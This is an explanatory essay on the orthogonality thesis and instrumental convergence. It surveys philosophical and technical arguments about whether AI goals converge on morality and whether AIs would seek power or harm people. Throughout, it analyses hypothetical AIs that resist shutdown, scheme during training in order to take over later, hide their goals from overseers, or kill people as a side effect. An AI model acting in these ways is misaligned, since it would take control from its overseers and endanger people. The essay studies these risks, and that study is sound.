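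Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the usual argument for AI risk depends on two meanings of "intelligence". People who warn that we could lose control of a superintelligence imagine something like a human mind but better at almost everything, which would include ethical reasoning. But when they claim that intelligence can go with any goal, they mean only skill at finding means to an end. Müller and Cannon compare this narrower skill to that of a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out his orders, and the broader kind to that of a general, who has to keep asking which goals matter now and may decide to lose a battle to win the war.

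Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved version of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. People who fear such a machine suppose that it might think of robbing a bank to bribe its opponent, or of killing everyone to improve its chances. To have these ideas, the machine would have to think beyond the stones on the board. If it can do that, Müller and Cannon ask, why would it not also notice that some things are more important than winning at Go?

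Häggström replies that the machine could consider that idea but might not conclude that it was true. Greater intelligence makes a mind less likely to believe false claims, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. If "more important" means "leads to more wins at Go", nothing is more important than winning, and the machine is right to reject the idea. If "wrong" means "contrary to the Ten Commandments", the machine would agree that killing everyone is wrong but carry on anyway, because it cares about Go and not about the Ten Commandments.

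The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a superintelligent paperclip maximiser couldn't see that preserving ecosystems was a better goal and adopt it. Häggström answered that if it did, its goal had never really been paperclips, but something like "make paperclips until you find a worthier goal". He later admitted that this answer was partly circular, since it assumes that a mind can have a fixed final goal, which his opponents doubt.

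### Knowing what is right and doing it

The argument depends mostly on the premise about motivation. Suppose there are moral truths and the Go machine has discovered all of them. It might still never act on them, like the cube-maker with the top score in ethics. People would then be no safer than if the machine had never thought about ethics, and they might be less safe, because a machine that understands morality can predict what will make people trust it.

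Häggström describes realism, discovery and motivation as highly contested, and cites a survey of professional philosophers that David Bourget and David Chalmers published in 2014. About 56% of respondents accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and 28% rejected or leaned against it. On moral motivation, about 35% favoured internalism, the view that moral judgement and motivation necessarily go together, while 30% favoured externalism, which denies this. The rest gave other answers.

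Even the 35% may not hold the view the argument depends on. Internalism usually means that anyone who sincerely judges something to be right must be at least slightly motivated to do it. A paperclip maximiser could satisfy this condition by never making such a judgement, while predicting perfectly what humans would call right. Or it could make the judgement, feel a slight pull towards sparing people, and want paperclips much more. The argument requires universalist moral internalism, the view that whoever truly understands what is right must be moved to do it, whatever kind of mind they have. The motive must also be strong enough to outweigh its other motives. Arbital introduced the name for lack of a standard one, and reports no known supporters among people familiar with the more advanced arguments for orthogonality. Arbital is on the other side of the dispute, but the survey doesn't show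 that the view has many supporters either.

Suppose a machine that shows no concern for people starts building Dyson spheres, shells of collectors that capture a star's light. A universalist internalist could say that the machine isn't really intelligent or doesn't truly understand morality, but that wouldn't change what the machine does. To argue that people are any safer, the internalist would have to show that a mind without good motives must be worse at building Dyson spheres. Bostrom treats this case like that of the man who ignores future Tuesdays. The machine might not be fully rational, but it could still plan superbly.

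According to Müller and Cannon, the claim that an AI could see what is right and still not be moved to do it is an extra assumption that needs its own defence. They also accept that a highly capable machine that only looks for means to its ends could do very serious damage, although they would not call it a superintelligence. A government worried about that damage would have much the same reason to care about the machine's goals whatever the machine was called.

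If the whole Tall Order were true, the result would depend on what morality requires. Häggström notes that if the right thing to do is to maximize pleasure, a superintelligence that always did the right thing would turn our bodies into hedonium. Müller and Cannon themselves think there are some arguments that human extinction would be ethically best. So the Tall Order would give us reason to expect an outcome that is good by the standards of the true morality, but people might not survive it.

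Häggström is sceptical of the Tall Order but doesn't think anyone can dismiss it. If someone would otherwise put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10%, and thinks there is a one in five chance that the Tall Order is true and would prevent it, they should lower their estimate to 8%.

### Working out what a paperclip is

Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, argues for a kind of moral convergence that doesn't begin with moral truths. He starts with the practical problem of what counts as a paperclip when a machine is told to maximise them. Do staples count? Does a paperclip count if it is only 20 nanometres long, exists only in a simulation, or could never hold paper because all the paper has been turned into paperclips? Programmers couldn't settle all these questions in advance, so the machine would have to work out its final goal for itself.

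A machine that corrects its final goal seems to need a deeper goal to correct it by, but then the deeper goal was its final goal all along. Petersen's solution to this puzzle is that the machine can aim for coherence. It adjusts its beliefs and possible goals until they fit together, without treating any as fixed. Scrooge may have done something like this when he worked out what he really wanted from life.

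From here, Petersen moves towards ethics in several steps:

1. A coherent agent has to cooperate with its future selves. Someone who books a painful operation for next Tuesday to save money on anaesthetic, and knows that she will try to cancel it when Tuesday comes, is at war with herself.
2. A program can copy and rewrite itself, so it has no sharp line between its future selves and its descendants. What connects them is a shared goal.
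3. The same connection runs backwards, to the people who built the machine. In working out its goal, the machine should therefore take account of what they wanted paperclips for.
4. Those people's goals are connected in turn to the goals of others, so the machine ends up looking for a goal that fits with everyone's. Petersen thinks that this simply is ethical reasoning.

The step from the machine back to its builders is the hardest to accept. A paperclip maximiser wants its descendants to share its goal because they will then make more paperclips, but this gives it no reason to adopt its ancestors' goals. Many people know that natural selection shaped them to leave descendants, yet use contraception without feeling that they have misunderstood their own goals. Coherence also doesn't settle how the machine should fill in the details of its goal. It could coherently decide that the smallest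 and most easily made shapes count as paperclips. Petersen mentions a similar objection from the philosopher Allan Gibbard, who thinks there could be a thoroughly coherent Caligula who aimed to maximise suffering.

Petersen gives about a 30% chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical, because each step of his argument seems plausible to him but all of them together are much less likely to be true. For example, five independent claims that are each 80% likely have about a one in three chance of all being true. He also concedes that if programmers could exactly specify a simple goal, such as making clips of a certain alloy, shape and size, his argument would not apply and "we would still be in serious trouble".

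### Bargains and threats

An AI might change its goal for reasons that have nothing to do with morality. Following a suggestion from Armstrong, Häggström pictures the goal as a point that moves whenever the AI revises it. The point could settle almost anywhere if the orthogonality thesis is right, but it always settles in the same place if the Tall Order is right. There could also be a moderate number of stopping points, in which case alignment researchers would have to find the good ones and start the AI close enough to reach one.

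Coercion could change an AI's goal. Häggström imagines that a more powerful AI captures a paperclip maximiser and can read its program. The captor threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the paperclip maximiser adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems. If it does, the captor will maintain a pile of 10^17 paperclips the size of Kebnekaise, Sweden's highest mountain. The paperclip maximiser calculates that it will get more paperclips by giving in, so it rewrites its goal.

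Ordinary bargaining could also cause such changes, as Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) show in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*. Suppose an AI promises to reward Alice if she treats it well. Alice foresees that it will gain nothing by rewarding her afterwards, so she treats it badly. The AI would do better if it could visibly rewrite itself to dislike breaking promises. In the paper's story, a young paperclip maximiser fears that its programmers will switch it off. To win their trust, it changes its goal to give their wishes the same weight as paperclips, and later extends the goal to include the rest of humanity.

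An AI would have this reason to change its goal only if other agents were powerful enough to matter and could see at least part of that goal. Miller and colleagues consider three situations. An AI that is far more powerful than anyone else has no need to change. One that faces a few strong rivals will probably change somewhat. If many AIs are competing so fiercely that any slight disadvantage could be fatal, they will give up almost all of their original goals in favour of whatever helps them survive. None of this pushes an AI towards happiness as such, and humans would benefit only while they had something to offer or threaten and could check that the change was real.

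### Would it be irrational to give up a goal?

The Gandhi story depends on the assumption that it would be irrational for an agent to give up its goal. The philosophers Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) dispute this in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*. They distinguish choosing suitable means to an end from choosing the end itself for good reasons. People who predict that AIs will protect their goals rely only on the first kind of rationality. But the philosophers argue that an agent that abandons a goal never fails to take the required means to a goal it has, because it hasn't yet failed before the change and no longer has the goal afterwards.

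A critic in a LessWrong discussion of the timing problem replied with a story about Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose interest overnight. She doesn't press it, and the wall stays unfinished. The critic said Marian was irrational when she decided not to press the button, because she still wanted a blue wall then and ignored something she needed to get one.

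The dispute partly concerns how an agent scores the future. Call its goal today V₀, its goal on day *t* V*ₜ*, and the state of the world on that day *sₜ*. An agent could choose the plan with the highest expected value of

Σ V₀(*sₜ*)

which judges every day by today's goal, or of

Σ V*ₜ*(*sₜ*)

which judges each day by the goal it will have then. Suppose that an AI can make ten paperclips today and ten tomorrow. Tonight it could rewrite itself to give any world at all a score of 1,000, after which it would make no more paperclips. By today's goal, the plans score 20 and 10, so the AI leaves itself alone. If it judges each day by that day's goal, they score 20 and 1,010, so it rewrites itself.

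A theorem in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan, Daswani and colleagues, 2016) describes the second result. The paper calls such agents "hedonistic" and shows that one can get the maximum score by adopting a goal that every possible future satisfies. This is not convergence on happiness, because the agent need not feel anything and it maximises its own score, not other people's happiness.

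Southan says he and his co-authors don't assume either method of scoring and aren't predicting that AIs will change their goals. He accepts that keeping a goal usually helps an agent achieve it, and that there may be other reasons to expect AIs to keep theirs. The Marian objection seems right for any machine that judges all its options by its present goal, such as the paperclip maximiser Yudkowsky described to Pearce. For other machines, the timing problem is a reason to be less confident that their goals will last. But it doesn't show whether their goals would get better or worse, since a machine that could rationally stop pursuing paperclips could also rationally stop pursuing kindness.

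### Christiano's doubts

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, accepts that AIs won't automatically be good, but he doubts the strong form of the thesis. In the comments on Arbital's entry, Yudkowsky proposed counting the thesis as true if a paperclip maximiser could think at least 95% as efficiently as any other agent with the same resources, and match its technology. He was about 99% confident that it could. Christiano thought that was much too confident, even if the required efficiency were only 50%. He also thought the argument from agents with unlimited computing power was irrelevant to efficiency.

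He suggested several ways in which some goals might cost more than others:

- A powerful AI may contain many internal processes, some of which are good mainly at spreading themselves. An AI with a particular goal would have to keep suppressing these, whereas one that simply wanted to expand its influence might let them grow.
- Some useful learning methods may work only for goals about an AI's own sensory input. Redirecting them towards something in the outside world might use up a constant share of its resources.
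- An AI's goal may have to guide even its small-scale behaviour. A complicated goal would then take more effort to pursue than a simple one.

In each case, the goal of promoting human values is more likely to be put at a disadvantage than the goal of making paperclips, because human values are complicated and concern the outside world. That is why Christiano wrote that most plausible failures of orthogonality would be "bad news, perhaps very bad news". If he is right, intelligence favours some goals, but we should not expect human happiness to be among them. AIs built to care about people might be at a disadvantage against AIs whose only goal was to spread.

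He didn't think a small disadvantage would be disastrous. In a simple model, two projects race to control the future, and luck often makes one of them twice as productive as the other. A project that is 5% less productive on average still wins about 48% of the time. He worried more that people might believe a safe method was a tenth as efficient as its rivals when it was a millionth as efficient.

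### What would selection favour?

If many AIs compete, the ones that spread most successfully will become common, whatever their makers intended. The essay *Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis* compares an AI's initial goal to a pencil balanced on its point. It may stay up for a long time, but a puff of wind will eventually knock it over. An AI that doesn't spend effort on paperclips would get better at surviving than one that does, and would replace it.

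In April 2026, the pseudonymous writer lumpenspace took this argument further in *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*. Lumpenspace accepts that paperclip maximisers are possible and that intelligence doesn't lead to human morality, but doubts that an AI which keeps improving itself would hold on to a trivial goal. As it learned more physics, it would have to keep translating "paperclip" into new and stranger terms. It would also have to resist useful changes to its own motives while competing with rivals that pursued power and intelligence directly. These disadvantages might be small, but they could decide a long enough contest.

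Lumpenspace finds some support in human history. Our ancestors evolved an urge to explore the next valley and a wish for status. Once they were intelligent enough, these drives grew into cosmology, rockets and mathematics. Lumpenspace concludes that goals broaden as minds become more capable, and that if goals converge on anything, they will converge on intelligence itself.

The human evidence is mixed, since people with rockets and mathematics still want food, sex and status much as their ancestors did. One reader replied that ants are very successful without much intelligence, and that huge numbers of simple, fast-changing programs might beat a few brilliant ones. An AI could also avoid competition by defeating all its rivals early. Lumpenspace calls this the crux, and replies that such an AI would still need great intelligence to stay in control. But it could want that intelligence in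 order to make paperclips. With no rivals left, a small loss of efficiency would no longer threaten it.

If lumpenspace is right, AIs might not make paperclips in the end, but an AI devoted to becoming more intelligent could still use our atoms. Translating "human happiness" into new physics would take at least as much effort as translating "paperclip", so selection would gradually eliminate a kind goal by the same process. Lumpenspace says that a real superintelligence might not care whether we survive.

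Selection could favour cooperation in some conditions. A commenter on *Beliefs are chosen to serve goals* gives the example of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating once but both do better over time if they cooperate. Minds that had known only this game might all come to value cooperation. But players in this game can punish each other, and humans may not be able to punish a superintelligence.

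People could also do the selecting. A commenter on *Orthogonality is expensive* suggests that if AI improves very slowly, and people delete every system that tries to do something harmful, the survivors will tend to be friendly. Of these mechanisms, only this one selects for what people want. It works only if the AIs don't hide their goals, since otherwise people would also be selecting the ones that were best at deceiving them. It also requires people to keep checking each AI's goals, so they could not leave those goals to chance.

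## What would an AI with a randomly chosen goal do?

If neither understanding nor reflection corrects an AI's goal, how it treats people depends on which goal it happens to have. The paperclip maximiser shows that this goal could be worthless to people, but not how likely that is. To work that out, we need a probability distribution over goals, which gives each possible goal a chance of being the AI's.

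The word "arbitrary" doesn't supply such a rule. Someone who takes a tin from a cupboard without looking chooses arbitrarily, but the chance of getting soup depends on what is in the cupboard.

### Three distributions over goals

The simplest rule for choosing a goal at random treats all outcomes alike. Suppose the world could turn out in 1,000 ways. In one of them everyone is very happy, and in another everything is paperclips. An AI independently gives each outcome a random score, then brings about the one that scores highest. Every outcome is equally likely to come first, so the AI has a 0.1% chance of making everyone very happy, a 0.1% chance of turning everything into paperclips, and a 99.8% chance of doing something else.

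Other outcomes might also be good for people. If people thrive in ten of the 1,000, the chance of a good result is 1%. But if we list only two outcomes, "people thrive" and "people don't thrive", the same reasoning gives 50%. The estimate changed only because we changed the list of outcomes, and there is no obviously correct list.

The answer also depends on the assumption that the scores are independent. An AI might give the ten good outcomes the same score but score each of the 990 bad ones separately. The good outcomes would then have one score among 991, and the chance of a good result would fall to 1/991. If instead the AI gave all 990 bad outcomes the same score and scored each good one separately, the chance would rise to 10/11, or about 91%.

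No machine could store a separate random score for every possible arrangement of atoms, so any goal that fits inside a real AI has to be much simpler than that. This means we can't conclude that the chance of a good result is almost zero just because hardly any of these arrangements contain living people.

A different rule therefore favours simple goals, for example by halving a goal's probability for every extra binary digit needed to describe it. A goal with a description ten digits shorter would then be 1,024 times as likely. This seems bad for people, since human values are complicated. But the length of a description depends on the language. The goal that people thrive has a short description in a language with a single word for "thriving". An AI that had learned the concept from human writing might have something like that word.

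The remaining rule gives each goal the probability that some actual training method would produce it. This is the distribution that matters to anyone deciding whether to build an AI, and learning it requires experiments on trained systems. It may be very different from the other two. A company that trains an AI to do a task is presumably more likely to get an AI whose goal is to do that task than one with any particular strange goal.

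### Does counting goals tell us anything?

People who worry about AI sometimes argue directly from the number of bad goals. Joe Carlsmith, an AI safety researcher, has given a careful version of this argument about "schemers", AIs that behave well in training because they want to gain power later. An honest AI needs fairly specific goals to do well in training, but a schemer could have almost any long-term goal, because it behaves well only to achieve that goal later. So more of the possible AIs that do well in training are schemers, and other things being equal, we should expect training to produce one.

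In February 2024, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope criticised this reasoning in AI Optimists' essay *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. They applied the same reasoning to whether a neural network learns to answer new questions correctly or only memorises its training examples. Far more of the possible networks memorise the examples and answer new questions arbitrarily. The reasoning therefore implies that training should nearly always produce a network that memorises, which is known to be false.

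Their example is a network that learns to add pairs of four-digit numbers. There are 100 million pairs and 19,999 possible sums, so there are about 10^430,100,828 ways to assign an answer to every pair. In the experiment, researchers trained the network on 992 problems. About 10^430,096,561 of the possible assignments are correct on all 992, and the share of these that are also correct on even half of the remaining problems is too small for standard software to compute. Yet trained networks learn to add numbers they haven't seen.

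A network can do well on the examples and badly on everything else. Another group deliberately trained networks to do this, and found them close to the good ones that ordinary training reaches. Ordinary training evidently doesn't pick at random from all the networks that fit the examples.

Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which assigns every possibility the same probability when we have no reason to favour any. It works for dice because people make dice to land evenly. Elsewhere it can give any event a probability of 50%, since the event either happens or doesn't. We made this mistake when we divided the world into "thrive" and "don't thrive", and the 1% figure relies on the same principle. The AI Optimists essay also rejects the appeal to simplicity. If we call a goal "simple" because it has a short description in a language designed to give likely goals short descriptions,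 then "simple" just means "likely".

Carlsmith told Belrose and Pope that he was more persuaded by a looser argument. There seem to be many ways for a model to end up scheming, so without some account of why training would avoid them all, we should take the possibility seriously. Belrose and Pope answered that one could once have said the same about memorising. But that would have been reasonable, because memorising was a real worry until people tried large networks. They could easily test for it by giving a network new problems and marking its answers. It is much harder to find out what an AI would do if it had the chance to take over, because a safe test can't give it that chance.

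Belrose and Pope also doubt that an AI has a goal stored inside it, separate from its habits of behaviour. They compare AIs to frogs. Natural selection could not favour frogs that aim at flies over frogs that aim at small black dots, because both kinds catch the same flies and eat equally well. This is reassuring as long as the pond stays the same, but the difference would matter a great deal in a pond full of black pellets, and a powerful AI could change its surroundings far more than a frog can.

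Their criticism shows that "training will probably produce a bad goal" doesn't follow from "most possible goals are bad", but it doesn't show that training will produce a good one.

### Predicting what an AI would do without knowing its goal

We may be able to predict some of what an AI would do without knowing its goal. In *Instrumental Convergence*, another part of the online companion to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares compare AIs to drivers, who are going to different places but nearly all have to stop for fuel. They argue that a superintelligence would be more likely to get whatever it wanted if it kept running, gathered resources, improved its technology and stopped people from building rivals.

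A small example shows why this might be so. An AI can turn left, which leads to one outcome, or right, which lets it choose later among three others. Its scores for the four outcomes are random and independent. It will turn right if its favourite is one of the three, which has a probability of 3/4. If turning right kept 99 outcomes open, the probability would be 99%. We can therefore predict the AI's behaviour fairly well without knowing what it wants.

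The example assumes that keeping options open costs nothing. Suppose that the scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that turning right carries a probability *p* of a failure worth 0 to the AI. The probability that it turns right is then

(1 − *p*) × 3/4

With a one in three risk of failure, this is exactly 1/2, and our ability to predict the AI's choice has gone.

### Reassigning the rewards

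Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved a general version of this result in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They studied agents that move between states, collect a reward in each, and always choose the best course of action. They left the rewards unspecified and asked what happens when we reassign the same rewards to different states.

In the left-or-right example, suppose the rewards for the four outcomes are 10, 3, 2 and 1. There are 24 ways to assign them. Going left is best in the 6 where the left-hand outcome gets the 10, and going right is best in the other 18. Any four different numbers would give the same result, so we don't have to assume anything about how large the rewards are.

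The proof works by swapping rewards. Suppose the futures available on the right include a copy of everything available on the left, with different states in the same pattern. If an assignment of rewards makes left better, swapping each left-hand state's reward with that of its copy makes right better. So at least as many assignments favour right as favour left. The paper defines power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and measures it by how well an agent could do from a given position, averaged over many possible rewards. Positions with more options have at least as much power on most assignments.

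Being switched off is usually a state that an agent can never leave. An agent that cares about its average reward over the long run will avoid it under most assignments of rewards, because it could end up in many other states instead. The paper's example is Pac-Man, in which ghosts kill the player. Under most assignments of rewards, it is best not to die straight away, even though most of them look nothing like the game's real scoring system.

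"Most" here means most of the possible reassignments, each counted equally. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some may be more likely than others in practice, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward. They proved their theorems only for agents that behave perfectly in environments with a finite number of states, but they expect the main conclusions to hold more widely.

### Gallow's three biases

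Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* tests the idea of a random goal most directly. Gallow imagines a superintelligence, Sia, whose desires are sampled at random from all possible desires. He assumes that she is no more likely to favor one outcome than another, that the value she gives an outcome is as likely to be above average as below it by any given amount, and that knowing one of these values doesn't help us predict the others. He counts Sia's own actions as part of the outcome, so she can have preferences about what she does. For example, if she wants to calculate digits of pi, she might prefer not to interrupt her calculations to attack people.

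In a single decision between two actions, Sia is equally likely to prefer either one. This is true whatever the actions are, even if one is to seize power and the other is to do some gardening. The result is consistent with the left-or-right example, where the AI is more likely to turn right only because turning right gives it a further choice.

Gallow finds three ways in which Sia's behaviour is predictable. One is that she tends to prefer actions that leave less to chance, provided that she has at least three to choose from and her desires follow a bell curve. The reason is that an action with many possible results gets a score that averages over all of them, and averages are seldom extreme. The spread of the scores we might expect for an action *a* is proportional to

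√(Σ P(*w* | *a*)²)

The spread is 1 if an action's result is certain, and about 0.71 if a coin toss decides between two results. An action with a wide spread is more likely to be Sia's favourite, and also more likely to be the one she likes least. In Gallow's example with three actions, Sia chooses them with probabilities of about 38%, 33% and 29%. He sees no reason to think that this bias favours gathering resources or becoming more intelligent. If anything, it may work against becoming more intelligent, because the results of doing so are hard to predict.

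Sia also tends to keep her present desires. Suppose she can choose between prizes A and B, or change her desires first, after which she would certainly choose A. She can therefore keep her desires and get A, keep them and get B, or change them and get A. If each outcome is equally likely to be her favourite, she keeps her desires with probability 2/3. This supports what Bostrom and Yudkowsky say about AIs protecting their goals, although Gallow also describes decisions in which changing her desires would serve Sia better.

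Finally, as in the left-or-right example, Sia tends to choose actions that may give her more choices later. Gallow shows that this is not a preference for staying alive. In one example, she can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, with a one in six chance of death. Each time she survives, she gets the same choice again. Many more plans begin with roulette than with the safe option, so a Sia who picks a plan and sticks to it will probably play. Killing everyone might also leave her with fewer choices, because other people give her decisions to make.

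He adds that "more likely" doesn't mean "likely". A person asked for a number between one and a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but probably won't say either. Similarly, even if random desires make Sia more likely to exterminate humanity than to devote herself to dancing the Macarena, extermination may still be improbable. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks random goals make catastrophe nearly certain, but even an improbable catastrophe can be worth preventing.

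### When is one position more powerful than another?

Turner and colleagues measure power by an average, and Gallow counts choices. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) looks for a definition that relies on as few assumptions as possible. He calls a goal random if it meets three conditions. Swapping the scores of any outcomes must not change how likely the goal is, no range of possible scores can have zero probability, and the agent must almost certainly care about something. Unlike Gallow, he doesn't assume that the scores are independent.

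An agent's power is then the range of results it could bring about, where a result may be a certainty or a gamble with known odds. Tarsney compares positions in four ways and proves what a random agent would do when it has to choose between them:

| How position A compares with position B | What a random agent does |
|---|---|
| A offers everything that B offers, and more | It is more likely to choose A than B |
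| A extends B's range in every direction | It is practically certain to choose A |
| A offers everything that B offers, and more, after some outcomes change places | It is at least as likely to choose A as B |
| A extends B's range in every direction, after some outcomes change places | It is more likely to choose A than B |

Survival fits the top row, if we simplify a little, because a surviving agent could get the same result as a destroyed one by doing nothing, and it has other options too. Free information also fits the top row, because an agent can always ignore it. Money, energy and computing power come closer to the second row, since they can raise the chance of success at almost anything. In second-row cases, an agent would even accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to get the better position.

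Real choices seldom fit these rows, because nearly every action rules something out. Tarsney proves that no definition of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict what random agents will choose. His proof uses a choice between two positions like these, shown here with ten outcomes. In the first, the agent can rule out any one outcome, and the other nine are then equally likely. In the second, it can make any one outcome three times as likely as each of the others, so that outcome has a probability of 3/12 and each of the others 1/12.

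An agent that objects to only one of the ten outcomes prefers the first position, where it can avoid that outcome for certain, to the second, where it faces a 1/12 chance of it. An agent that wants only one of the ten prefers the second position, which gives it a 25% chance of success instead of about 11%. Both positions give the agent some control over what happens, but we can't say which one a random agent would choose unless we know how common the two kinds of agent are. So we still have to decide which distribution to use, which the appeal to instrumental convergence was meant to avoid.

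It matters much less if an AI could get absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome for certain. No option is better for an agent of this kind, because absolute power lets it have whatever it likes best. Nearly absolute power is almost as attractive. In the example with 1,000 outcomes, suppose again that the scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The AI's favourite outcome will typically score about 0.999, while a random one will average 0.5. If the AI would otherwise have to accept a random outcome, it should try for absolute power even if the chance of failure is nearly one half and failure means the worst possible result.

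An AI that could expect 0.95 without seizing power should accept only about a one in twenty risk to seize it. Tarsney therefore thinks power-seeking is much easier to predict in an AI with a good chance of near-absolute power than in one among many others of similar strength. In a world like ours, trying to become powerful is dangerous, and it rules out a quiet private life.

### More power than what?

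Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, objects that a claim about useful means is incomplete until it names the alternative. For example, whatever Brett wants, he is probably more likely to get it if he cooks and eats people than if he cooks and eats poison. This is no reason to fear Brett, because he will rarely have only those two choices.

Sharadin thinks the argument about resources makes the same mistake. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with enormous resources than with none, but an AI will seldom have to choose between the two, and we could make sure of this by giving every AI a basic income. To show danger, the argument would have to claim that almost any goal is easier to achieve with enormous resources than with moderate ones, which Sharadin argues is false. For example, someone who wants a stick of gum is as likely to get it with one dollar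 as with a million, and someone who wants to be middle class is better off without the million.

An AI with an open-ended goal, such as calculating as many digits of pi as possible, could always use more computers. But Sharadin points out that having resources is different from pursuing them. He would happily have many millions of dollars, but would rather not spend his life trying to get them. Pursuing enormous resources is also harder than pursuing moderate ones, and may fail in worse ways.

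These are good objections to the claim that nearly every possible goal leads to a struggle for resources. They are weaker for an AI with many goals, since one open-ended goal is enough to make it seek more resources. Yudkowsky and Soares's imagined AI satisfies nearly all its preferences with a few stars, then uses the rest to make titanium cubes. How hard it is to acquire resources also depends on who is trying. A person gives up most of a working life to become a millionaire, but an AI that could copy itself might give up very little. Gallow warns against assuming this, because what counts as a sacrifice depends on what an agent wants, and we don't know what the AI wants. That is true of random goals, but an AI that can do several things at once has to give up less for each of them, whatever it wants.

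*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) separates three claims about power. The weakest is that power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals. A stronger claim is that many agents would therefore pursue it. The argument for catastrophe depends on the much stronger claim that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

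He also argues that Turner and colleagues' theorem has an implausible consequence. Suppose we replace the single "switched off" state with a large network of states called Dreamland, which an agent can enter but never leave. Inside, it can move around freely and do harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most assignments of rewards favour going there. We could then make AIs safe by telling them about Dreamland. If that sounds absurd, presumably the reason is that an intelligent agent would see that all the states in Dreamland are much the same. In that case, the number of states is not a good guide to what the agent would do.

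A theorem about most assignments of rewards depends on how we divide the world into states and on whether the assignments are equally likely. This is the same problem that led us to both 1% and 50% for the same AI. In Thorstad's other example, he values helping an old lady cross the road at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers describes someone who would rob her, and if we add blackmail and murder to the list, many more swaps lead to crime. The number of such swaps doesn't make Thorstad any more likely to commit a crime, because his values came from his upbringing and not from a random shuffle.

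Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, objects that power-seeking theorems ignore the designers. We want to know what will happen given the choices designers will actually make, not what would happen if they exercised no judgement. He also objects that the theorems leave out moral understanding, which even existing AI systems have to some extent. This objection is weaker, because an AI can understand morality without being motivated by it.

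These critics have shown that we can't get from "the goal could be anything" to "the AI will probably try to take over". But an AI will still probably try to get near-absolute power if it has at least one open-ended goal, a good chance of succeeding, and no strong objection to what it would have to do. Nearly all the disagreement is then about how often AIs will meet these conditions. That depends on how people build AIs and what they let the AIs do, so we can't work it out from the theorems.

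### From seeking power to harming people

An AI could seek power without harming anyone. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, all so eager to please that they would accept any topping one of them suggested. By his definition, each friend has absolute power over the pizza, and nobody has lost anything. Thorstad notes that an agent might want to be in the best possible position to benefit humanity or save the whales.

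Agents that want different things and won't give way compete for power. An AI in that position can be sure of getting what it wants only if people can't stop it. Turner and colleagues conjecture that their agents would tend to gather resources at the expense of others. But they say they don't yet formally understand when or why seeking power leads an agent to disempower others, and no theorem discussed here establishes this.

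Yudkowsky and Soares argue that humans would pose a particular threat to such an AI. People could switch it off, or build another superintelligence that it would have to share the universe with, so it would want to take away their ability to do either. This is plausible for an AI that is still vulnerable, but less clear for one that is already secure, which could leave people alive and still stop them from building rivals. Such an AI might still want the land, energy and materials that people depend on. Whether it took them would depend on how much it would gain and whether it cared about people even slightly.

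## Would an AI with alien goals keep people alive and well?

An AI whose main goal has nothing to do with people might seem likely to leave them alone once nobody can switch it off or take anything from it. It wouldn't hate anyone, and it could pursue its goal elsewhere, since the universe is full of matter and energy that nobody is using.

### Death as a side effect

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares explains why he doesn't expect an AI with alien goals to keep people alive and well. Living things contain energy, which is why animals eat them, and an AI could use them as fuel. The sun supplies vastly more, but the AI could use both. It would have a reason to burn forests and people as long as doing so yielded more energy than it used.

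It could also kill people indirectly. If it surrounded the sun with collectors to capture all the light, the Earth would freeze. If it built enough factories on Earth, their heat might boil the oceans. People have wiped out many species in a similar way, by taking over their habitats without wanting them dead.

Soares adds that killing people would be easier than watching them forever to make sure they didn't build a rival. An AI that had already won might not need to guard against rivals, but it would still have a use for energy and materials.

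Yudkowsky argues in the essay *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024) that an AI wouldn't spare people the sunlight they need just because it easily could. He is answering the common reply that the solar system is big enough for an AI to leave people what they need. Seen from the sun, the Earth covers about 4.5 ten-billionths of the sky, so an AI that left a gap in its solar collectors for our sunlight would give up that share of the sun's output. The same share of $170 billion, the fortune of the French businessman Bernard Arnault, is about $77. Arnault could easily send $77 to any particular stranger, but he doesn't, because he doesn't want to.

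So an AI would not have a reason to spare people simply because doing so would take few resources. But the example also shows that very little concern for people would be enough, since Arnault would surely spend $77 to save the life of anyone he cared about at all.

An AI might also be content with a few solar panels and never build the collectors. Yudkowsky expects that a company with such an AI would go on to build a more ambitious one. He also thinks a lazy AI might create a hard-working one to serve it. If several AIs shared power, just one that wanted to expand could make the Earth uninhabitable, unless the others stopped it.

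### People as a means to something else

An AI might keep people because they were useful. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of AI research, has suggested that an AI that valued simplicity would love human beings because they are good at simplifying things. Elon Musk's company xAI similarly hopes that an AI devoted to truth and curiosity would want people around.

Yudkowsky and Soares answer this in *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution* with the example of an AI that loves symmetry. People are roughly symmetrical, and they make a lot of wheels. But an AI could rearrange their atoms into something far more symmetrical, or into factories that make wheels faster. Even if its idea of symmetry somehow ranked humans above everything else, the AI would do better to clone the most symmetrical person alive and store the copies using as few resources as possible.

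Chickens show what can happen to animals that are the best means to an end. People have no cheaper way to make eggs, so they keep chickens in enormous numbers, often in miserable conditions. Breeders have produced chickens with breasts so large that they can't walk. Farms treat chickens better only when somebody with some power cares about them for their own sake.

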